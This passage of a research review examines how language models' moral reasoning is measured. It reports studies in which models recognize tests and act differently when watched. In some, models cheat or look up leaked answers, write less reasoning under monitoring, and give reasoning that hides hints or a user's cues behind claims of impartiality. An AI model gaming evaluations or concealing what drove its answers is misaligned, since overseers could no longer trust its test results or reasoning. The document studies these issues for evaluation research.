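All 14 models' final answers scored higher than the philosophers' essays, even Claude Sonnet 4's answers, which were shorter than the essays. The models may have reasoned better than the philosophers, or the scores may depend more on how many points an answer covers than on how well it argues. The second explanation seems more likely, since someone writing a good essay leaves out points that don't affect the conclusion. The comparison is rough, though, because the models' averages cover 500 dilemmas.

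### Asking models to write the list

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench underestimates models because an open answer doesn't include everything a model could say. They asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done, and had the same judge check how much of the expert's rubric each model's rubric captured. The table compares the results for 100 dilemmas with the scores of the same models' open answers.

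| Model | List | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Listing criteria is still a production task, so this difference only resembles the human gap between recognition and production. The model gets a more demanding prompt, but no considerations to choose from. Chiu and colleagues asked for "corresponding reasoning and decision", while Zhu and Lazar asked for at least 20 criteria and named five categories for them, such as "Logical Process" and "Harmless Outcome". In a closer counterpart to the DIT, the model would see the experts' criteria mixed with irrelevant ones and have to say which matter.

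Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify morally relevant facts about as comprehensively as experts. The results for the four small models at the bottom of the table make this hard to accept without qualification. Mistral 7B's lists captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its open answers scored almost 18 points lower. Small models may know nearly as much as large ones about what matters in these dilemmas, or almost any model may be able to do well on this measure.

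The stories make the task easier. Chiu and colleagues instructed a model to lengthen many of them by adding conflicting loyalties, professional risks and time pressure, so nearly every sentence contains something to consider. A model could produce the criteria about the grant, the treatment and Maya by turning each sentence about the expedition into a criterion. Other criteria, such as stating a clear conclusion, apply to almost any dilemma.

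Models also lose no points for listing too many criteria. In one sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the experts' 23. The judge also applied a looser standard to lists. An open answer had to meet the criterion, but a list only had to make "the same underlying evaluative point". For example, if a criterion is about explaining how legal risks affect the decision, a model has to give that explanation in an open answer, but in a list it only has to write that a good answer would include one.

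A simple control would compare each list with the expert's rubric for a different dilemma. If Mistral 7B's list for a dilemma about a school prom covered 60 percent of the criteria for the Himalayan expedition, most of its score of 85.7 would come from points that fit any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar don't report this comparison.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the experts, 5,748 criteria appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 appeared only in an expert's. About 45 percent of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting actionable steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts' extra criteria were most often about consequences.

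One dilemma concerns a journalist who could write a feature about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the expert pointed out that the other members may be blameless and that someone else might write the feature anyway. Only GPT-5.4 suggested consulting an editor and noted that being a longtime fan could bias the journalist. Both made good points, so counting them doesn't show whether the expert or the model understood the dilemma better.

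### Rewording the criteria

Zhu and Lazar have stronger evidence that the experts' wording lowers scores. They found 5,181 pairs in which an expert's criterion and a model's had the same or nearly the same meaning, and had the judge apply both to the same answer. The answers met 81.4 percent of the experts' versions and 89.4 percent of the models'.

One pair of criteria concerns a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college. The expert's criterion was that the answer "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The model's criterion was that the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit the dog. The judge said that the same answer failed the expert's criterion but met the model's. Some pairs differ in scope as well as wording, but the gap was still 4 points among the most similar pairs.

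Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 look for expert criteria that were too specific to expect in most good answers, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed rewrites. The two models changed 44 percent of the criteria. For example, one criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version only required the answer to address the practical implications of refusing. Across 13 models, the average score for open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

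On the rewritten criteria, the average score of three strong models rose from 58.5 to 96.3, and that of two small models rose from 54.1 to 94.4. This increase supports the claim that the original scores underestimated what models can consider, since an excellent answer need not mention the therapist's difficulty. But the new criteria are so easy to meet that we learn little from the scores. Overall, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations a model has weighed.

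### Finding the relevant facts in a story

Like the DIT, a story that mentions only what matters presents considerations that somebody else has already selected. Kilov, Lazar and colleagues call this "pre-highlighting". Writers of dilemmas leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a question that shows where the conflict lies.

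Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes with this kind of help. Their second used 12 new scenarios with irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. In both, six models and a group of ordinary people identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment and listed what further information would be useful. Nearly 600 assessors per experiment then compared pairs of answers without being told to look for a particular verdict.

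The table shows how well the models identified relevant features. It gives the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one, calculated from the published coefficients (in brackets).

| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (0.33) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% (0.24) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (0.17) | 47% (-0.14) |
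| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (0.14) | 41% (-0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% (-0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The differences are modest, but Claude went from slightly better than people to clearly worse. It also went from better (0.18) to worse (-0.34) at weighing the features. No model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions in either experiment. The models therefore seem to be weak at deciding what matters, which a typical dilemma already makes clear.

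The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each story. This set a high standard in both experiments, so it doesn't readily explain the change. The new scenarios also differed from the published ones in several ways at once, which is a more serious problem. The models may have seen the published vignettes in training, and the assessors were mostly North American in the first experiment and mostly British in the second. Researchers could isolate the effect of irrelevant detail by writing each new story both with and without it.

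The assessors' preferences may also be an unreliable measure of moral skill. In the second experiment, the assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of ordinary people. Either the philosophers had no advantage on these stories, or the assessors couldn't recognize it. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the assessors.

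### Choosing the moral of a fable

Multiple-choice questions avoid differences in style because every model picks from the same answers. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables and asked models to choose each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that keeping her head is reward enough. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked," and one wrong answer is "Gratitude can turn pain into promise." The task tests whether a model understands a moral lesson, not whether it can decide what someone should do, so it is closest to the comprehension test that Rest and colleagues compared with the P score.

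Marcuzzo and colleagues also replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options." They also had people rate morals that three of the models wrote.

| Model | Five options | "None of the other options" is correct | Own moral, rated from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.4% | 6.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 14.7% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
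| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 30.1% | 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 17.3% | 3.76 |

Mistral 7B scored not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing, even though its lists had captured much of the experts' rubrics. It picked a moral that was based only on the fable's opening slightly more often than the right one. Nearly 10 percent of its replies were not in a valid format, so some of its errors were failures to follow instructions. Even so, these results suggest that a small model can write a list that looks comprehensive without being able to tell which lesson fits a story. For such a model, unlike for most people, recognizing a good answer may be harder than writing one.

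The results for the larger models depend just as much on the format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose the right moral when it was among the options, but in most cases chose a wrong one when it wasn't. About 38 percent of those wrong choices were morals it had called false when judging them alone. A high score on five-option questions therefore shows that a model can find the best fit, but not that it would reject a poor one. The DIT has a similar limitation, because respondents must rank four items even if none seems important.

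Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 11 percentage points on multiple choice, but by only a tenth of a point when people rated the morals each model wrote. Llama may write morals about as well as Claude but be worse at rejecting tempting wrong answers. The ratings may also be too coarse to show a difference, or may partly reflect polished wording. They varied widely even for a single model, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

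### When long lists cost points

The clearest test of a format effect changes only the instructions. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. They asked models to supply either the premises for a given conclusion or the conclusion from given premises.

The answers were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that it finds). Unlike Zhu and Lazar's measure, F1 penalizes extra claims. Models often listed three to six conclusions when only one was correct. Listing many claims had helped them cover an expert's rubric, but here it lowered their scores.

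When Kierans and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for a single conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. With the best format for each model, all five models in this part of the study scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

Choosing each model's best format after seeing the scores makes the models look more similar than they are. When Kierans and colleagues gave every model the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Some of the difference between models may therefore be real. The size of that lead is uncertain because the LLM judge agreed only moderately with a human rater. The judge could also give no credit when a model split one correct conclusion into two correct halves.

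### What a gap between formats means

Psychologists learned from the interview and the DIT that a score depends on the test format as well as the person, and the same is true for models. A researcher who used only rubric lists would conclude that Mistral 7B is nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at identifying what matters. One who used only five-option questions would miss how rarely Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects every option.

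Using several formats makes such errors easier to detect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) presents 20 dilemmas as rating scales, free-text questions and forced choices. The rating scales come in 48 versions, which vary the range and direction of the scale, the wording of the question, and whether the question is about an action or its alternative.

Rest's appeal to tacit knowledge applies less easily to language models, because the models in Zhu and Lazar's study could state the considerations when the prompt asked for a list. The models' open answers may have left some out because post-training had taught them to write answers of a certain length and style.

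The expert philosophers' essays support this simpler explanation. They earned only a little over half of the points on rubrics that other experts had written. The philosophers had about 500 words and had to choose what to include, so leaving a point out doesn't show that they grasped it only tacitly.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model to write an open answer as long as its list and to cover every important consideration, then having the judge apply the same standard to both. If the open answer covered about as much as the list, the gap would be due to length and instructions. If it still covered less, the model would be leaving out considerations that it can list on request. Researchers could then test whether those considerations affect its verdict.

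## Training and tests that reward good-sounding reasons

Raters may reward a justification for sounding fair and considerate, so post-training can teach a model to give reasons that sound that way. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people who wanted to make a good impression, but those people had their own views, which they could hide.

### What faking means for a model

Tetlock's students changed their stated opinions to suit the audience they expected, but changed their private notes much less. This difference is why we can call the stated opinions insincere. A model may have no equivalent of the private notes. If raters have rewarded appeals to human dignity thousands of times, the model makes such appeals because training made them probable, and those appeals may not hide a less flattering view.

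Desirability scales work poorly on language models for the same reason. If a chatbot marks "I have never intensely disliked anyone" as true, the statement may be accurate, or it may not apply to chatbots at all.

The idea of faking is still useful if a model's answers depend on signs that someone is testing it. Suppose a model tells a tester that a company must always warn customers about a dangerous heater, but leaves out the danger when it drafts the company's letters. The tester has learned little about how the model will act in ordinary use, whether or not the model has a private view. A model that also put the warning in the letters would not be faking, even if it had learned its whole justification from raters.

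A difference between settings doesn't prove deceit, though. Students write more formally in exams than in messages to friends, and a model may similarly infer from a question's format what kind of answer the user wants.

### Flattering answers and actual behavior

Early evidence that models answer differently when they see signs of being tested came from personality questionnaires. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from late 2023 in which models took a 100-item test of the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers started a new conversation for each batch of questions and varied the batch size. When GPT-4 answered 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores became more flattering on all five traits. The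 average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people.

Salecha and colleagues think that larger batches of questions let a model infer that it is taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 may also have been keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, but this can't fully explain the result, because its answers to single questions also became more flattering when the prompt named the survey.

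Some of the shift may have come from GPT-4 partly replacing noncommittal answers with definite ones in the larger batches, rather than from trying to make a good impression. Its average scores on single questions were all between 2.87 and 3.64, near the middle of the scale. The wording also mattered, since the shift fell by more than half when every item was a negation. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which suggests that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating memorized answers. These models are long out of date, but Salecha and colleagues expected similar effects on other well-known tests that people want to do well on. The Heinz dilemma and the DIT both fit that description.

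More recent models can give answers that make a good impression when asked to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented characters with assigned personalities. Each character was asked to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted every model's answers in a flattering direction on every trait.

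In this experiment, an honest answer was one that matched the model's assigned personality. A model that isn't playing a character has no such profile to depart from, and its usual answers may already be about as flattering as it can make them. So if a researcher told a model to fake good on the DIT and its score didn't rise, that would be poor evidence that the test resists faking.

Models' flattering self-descriptions are a problem partly because they don't reliably predict behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in several tasks. In one task, a model judged a moral dilemma alone, then again after reading a user's conflicting opinion. About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to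 the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user.

The result about agreeableness is the stronger of the two. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, so the links show only whether a model behaved differently on runs where it described itself differently. Post-training had made the self-descriptions more stable, which left less variation in them to link to behavior. Comparing models might have revealed more.

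Models can also misdescribe an answer while working it out. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. When the researchers varied which side was good, most models' estimates moved with it to some degree.

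In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. In a summary of its chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.6 starts with an estimate of 54 million and lowers it to 48, then 41, then 36 million, repeatedly saying that the estimate is honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause, though the comparison is unfair to Claude because Betley and colleagues developed their tasks mainly on Claude models. Still, someone who read only Claude's chain of thought from that run and believed it would have concluded that the estimate was impartial.

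### Recognizing a test

Language models can recognize most tests as easily as they recognize a personality survey. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected records of GPT-5.2 taking tests and talking to real users. They asked separate runs of the same model whether each record came from a test. They also measured how often GPT-5.2's original chain of thought had mentioned a possible alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

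| Source of the record | Identified as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| AIME, a public mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.9% | 0% |

The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, and it identified private tests almost as reliably as public ones. A newly written dilemma is therefore likely to be recognizable as a test too, because a short story that ends with "Should he have done that?" looks like an exam question whoever wrote it. Many of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests were requests for help with school assignments, and a message from a student who pasted in the Heinz dilemma would look much the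 same.

Some newer models also raise the possibility that they are being tested very often without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

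The 96 percent figure doesn't show how often the model's behavior changed as a result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how models handle warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. All six models also did worse in tests than in comparable real use.

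A smaller experiment by peralice (2026), described in the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, fits this pattern. peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs with the line and 34 percent without it. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53 percent of runs with it and 57 percent without. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

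A model that recognizes a famous dilemma can easily guess the purpose of the test. Textbooks present the Heinz story as a measure of moral reasoning and explain which answers count as mature. The model is in much the same position as Fisher and Sweeney's accounting students, who knew they were looking for the highest-level statements. Its answer can show that it can produce good reasons (claim 1). To learn how it would advise a hospital that can't afford a drug for every patient, a researcher would have to test it on requests that look like real ones.

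### When the training text includes the scoring rules

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes a test's questions or answers. For moral dilemmas, that text can include the story, good answers to it, and the criteria for scoring them, all of which have been in print for decades. Researchers also keep reusing human tests on models, which *Position* describes as a common approach, and their papers can add to the published dilemmas and high-scoring answers.

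A model that can search the web can find a test's answers without having memorized them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Answers to the test leak onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

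Leaked scoring criteria are more of a problem than leaked stories because they apply to every dilemma. A model that has learned that scorers reward universal principles can use this in a story about reporting a colleague, where a memorized answer about Heinz would help little. GPT-4's P scores on old and new dilemmas in English were nearly equal, which we would expect whether it had learned the criteria or reasoned well about both sets.

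Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with dilemmas in which the most principled-sounding reason doesn't apply. Suppose a doctor is considering whether to warn a patient's partner about the patient's infection, but the story mentions in passing that the partner already knows. An answer about the partner's right to life might score well under the published criteria, but a model that had taken the facts into account would answer that the warning wouldn't protect anyone.

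### Judges that reward familiar prose

Tests that use LLM judges may reward style again after training has already rewarded it. Developers often train these judges on the same kinds of ratings used to train the models being scored, so a judge may favor answers that resemble its own. If AI raters also helped with post-training, much the same preferences could influence both the model's answers and the judge's scores.

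Betley and colleagues found a related bias when they asked AI coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from more capable models. Anthropic's agent also favored answers labeled as Claude Opus 3 over those labeled as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

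A researcher can prevent this bias by removing the labels, but style is harder to remove because it is part of the answer. The closest measurement of wording's effect comes from Zhu and Lazar. Their judge was about 8 percentage points more likely to pass an answer on a criterion written by a model than on a similar one written by an expert. The judge may have been biased toward wording like its own, or the models may have written slightly easier criteria.

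Researchers could measure a preference for style directly by writing a strong and a weak argument about the same dilemma, each in both plain and elevated prose. If a judge scored the weak argument in elevated prose above the strong one in plain prose, its scores would be useless as evidence about reasoning. Adding more judges would not solve the problem, because judges with the same taste would agree with each other. This is another reason the agreement among Kasat and colleagues' three judges only weakly supports their stage scores.

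### Adapting the controls for human faking

Researchers can vary what a model reads about its audience, though promising it anonymity makes little sense because it has no reputation of its own to protect. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. Researchers could give a model the same dilemma with and without a statement that ethicists will grade its reasons. A difference would show that the audience matters, but not which answer is the model's "real" one.

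**Meaningless items** are easy to adapt but need rewriting, because the DIT's own nonsense items have been in print for years and a capable model can probably spot a sentence about "the epitome of eating" anyway. Items that make sense but don't bear on the story would be harder to reject. Researchers can also test the judge the same way, by giving it an eloquent answer that never addresses the dilemma. If the judge assigned that answer to Stage 5, it would fail the check that Rest designed for people.

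Researchers should keep using new dilemmas because they prevent a model from repeating a memorized answer. But new dilemmas don't hide that the model is being tested or remove the scoring criteria from its training.

Forced choice has the best experimental support. Okada and colleagues also presented their statements in 30 pairs, matched for how flattering they were, and asked which statement in each pair described the character better. The instruction to make a good impression had a significant effect in only 4 of 45 comparisons, down from all 45 on the rating scales. The answers still reflected the characters' assigned personalities reasonably well, though less accurately than honest ratings did. Some models' answers still shifted noticeably, so forced choice reduces faking but doesn't eliminate it.

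This method is harder to use for moral reasoning. One personality trait need not be better than another, but Kohlberg and Rest regarded postconventional reasons as better than lower-stage ones. Pairing the two kinds so that they sound equally good might remove some of what the test is supposed to measure. Researchers could instead pair two reasons that sound equally principled, only one of which fits the case. For the Heinz dilemma, one option could be whether a right to live comes before a right to profit, and the other whether a right to privacy comes before a right to profit. Choosing correctly would show that a model can tell which principle is relevant, but not that this principle guides its verdicts.

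Han and colleagues compared six small models with their post-trained versions. No equivalent comparison is possible in people, because nobody can test an adult as they would have been without their social upbringing. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, but not as reliably more conscientious or extraverted, so post-training didn't simply push every trait in the flattering direction. The researchers put the rise in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but they seem to have taken this from a regression coefficient that doesn't measure a difference in standard deviations, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

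Comparing a model before and after post-training would also be a good test of Kasat and colleagues' ventriloquism hypothesis. Models don't reliably answer questions before post-training, so researchers could give both versions the same written justifications and measure the probability each version assigns to them. If post-training made Stage 5 language more probable without improving the model's ability to pick out the facts that matter, that would support the hypothesis. The earlier version continues text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing, so it wouldn't be more sincere than the later one. Outside researchers usually can't get the earlier versions of closed models.

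Testing a model on conversations from ordinary use comes closest to observing people who don't know they are in a study. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified only 5.1 percent of the resulting conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations. The method helped predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release, though it underestimated the rate of one kind of misbehavior by a factor of 21.

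To study moral reasoning, researchers could select conversations in which people ask for advice about a real conflict, such as whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair. They could then change one fact in the user's message and compare the replies. They could do this without a developer's private records, because Williams and colleagues also got useful, though less accurate, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Real requests often omit facts an adviser would need, so scorers may disagree more about what a good reply contains than they would with test dilemmas. Students in Wark's research reasoned at lower stages about real dilemmas than about Kohlberg's, and only a similar comparison would show whether models do too.

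## Whether a model's stated reasons cause its verdict

Even if a model gave the same principled reasons in ordinary conversations as in tests, those reasons might not have caused its verdicts (claim 2). Researchers can test this more directly in models than psychologists can in people, because they can rerun a model with one thing changed and can also alter the computation that produces its answer.

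### Reasons before and after the verdict

The easiest thing to change is whether a model gives its reasons before or after its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Some prompts told the model to reason step by step and then decide, while others told it to decide and then give its reasons.

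An LLM judge matched each explanation to a list of 16 reasons. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning that they appeal to duties, rights or fairness. Samway and colleagues then calculated two indices:

- **Reasons index.** This is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. If six of a model's ten reasons are about outcomes and four are about duties, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
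- **Verdict index.** This covers only dilemmas with groups of different sizes, and divides the extra lives a model saved by the extra lives it could have saved. A model that saves five people instead of one, but in another case saves one instead of two, gains four of five possible extra lives and scores 0.8.

| Index | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, all dilemmas | 0.230 | 0.052 |
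| Reasons, dilemmas about age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Reasons, dilemmas about gender | -0.003 | -0.143 |
| Verdicts | 0.641 | 0.792 |

When models decided first, about 62 percent of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with about 53 percent when they reasoned first. Samway and colleagues write that chains of thought favor deontological reasons, but on average the reasons in those chains were slightly more consequentialist than deontological. Deontological reasons were the majority only for dilemmas about gender and social status.

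Models that reasoned first saved more people while talking less about outcomes, which seems odd. The way reasons were categorized explains part of this. Treating all lives as equal counts as deontological, though it is also a good reason to save five people instead of one. "Save the Strong" counts as consequentialist, though it can favor one athlete over five older people. Samway and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared four models before and after training on human preferences. After training, all four saved larger groups more often, but the three largest models cited outcomes less.

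Samway and colleagues suggest that models which decide first rely on associations from their training, such as between kinds of people and their value, and then construct consequentialist justifications, which would be post hoc rationalization. But the order of deciding and reasoning changed the verdicts as well as the reasons. A model that saved one doctor has a different choice to defend from a model that saved five criminals, and the doctor's future patients are an obvious reason to give. The reasons could therefore differ even if every explanation were accurate. Comparing only cases in which a model gave the same verdict in both orders would remove this problem.

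Asking for reasons first changed the models' verdicts, but this doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the change. Reasoning step by step may have made the models give more weight to the size of the groups, whatever principle they then cited.

Samway and colleagues also found that reasons were more strongly correlated with verdicts when the reasons came first. They take this as a sign that a chain of thought is more faithful than a later explanation, though they acknowledge that they can't establish causality. Their correlations are across models. A model whose training favored large groups might both mention numbers often and save more people, even if mentioning numbers had no effect on its verdicts.

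Editing the reasoning gives more direct evidence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. The reasoning's effect on the answers varied a great deal between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

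A researcher could do the same with the Heinz dilemma. If a model's reasoning rests on the wife's right to live, the researcher could replace the sentences about that right with an equally fluent passage about the druggist's rights and let the model finish. If the verdict was still that Heinz should steal, the original passage was probably not needed to reach it.

### Does the explanation mention a planted cue?

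Researchers can also plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings. Young recounts that Turpin and colleagues did this with language models in 2023 by adding biasing features to reasoning questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

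In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and gave them to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete.

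Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, using 498 questions about academic subjects. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that answer after reading a hint in words. An LLM judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of these cases overall. The rate varied by hint and by model, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

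| What the hint told the model | Cases disclosed |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to disclose pressure to be consistent or to agree with someone. This is discouraging for research on moral explanations, because a person who asks for moral advice often reveals what they already think.

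Some of the switches may have been accidental, though. Putting the wrong answer first, without any verbal hint, moved about 3 percent of answers to it. If accidental switches are about that common, they would make up over a quarter of the cases in the first row, and the model would have had no influence to disclose in those cases.

The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39 percent of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 74.8 percent in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59 percent. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', and the judges applied different standards. In Young's study, switching to a scoring method that relied mainly on keywords raised the measured disclosure rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Keywords can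 pick up a mention of the professor even when the model doesn't attribute its answer to him.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model disclosed cues only 7 percent of the time. They also found evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, make explanations less faithful.

In Young's keyword counts, about 87.5 percent of chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognized. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, scoring only the final justification will miss influences that appear in the chain of thought.

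### When the cue is someone's moral view

These hints concerned questions with a correct answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested something closer to moral reasoning. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. Each prompt included a cue about the user's outlook, for example that the user was a utilitarian (who judges actions by their effect on overall well-being) or a deontologist. The cue was in either the user's message or a document the model appeared to have retrieved. Some cues summarized the user's outlook, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

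Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the cue was not enough, because a model might write in its chain of thought that the user is a utilitarian and then argue for the utilitarian answer without saying that it chose the answer to suit the user. In every model, such statements of intent were rarer when the cue came from a retrieved document than when it came from the user's message, and also rarer when the model had to infer the user's outlook.

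The results show less about how often the cues changed the answers. Depending on the condition, the model took the side the cue favored in 43 to 58 percent of answers. But each question had two sides, and cues favored each side equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and always chose the same side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no side when the cue was absent. Some of the answers they classify as undisclosed tailoring may still have been unrelated to the user.

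They also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect tailoring. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer improved the score by no more than 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the cue was in a document.

Asking for more openness did not reliably fix the problem either. When the researchers told models to say how each source had shaped the answer, the difference between messages and documents shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of those seven, it shrank mostly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's message without disclosing it. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had only small effects.

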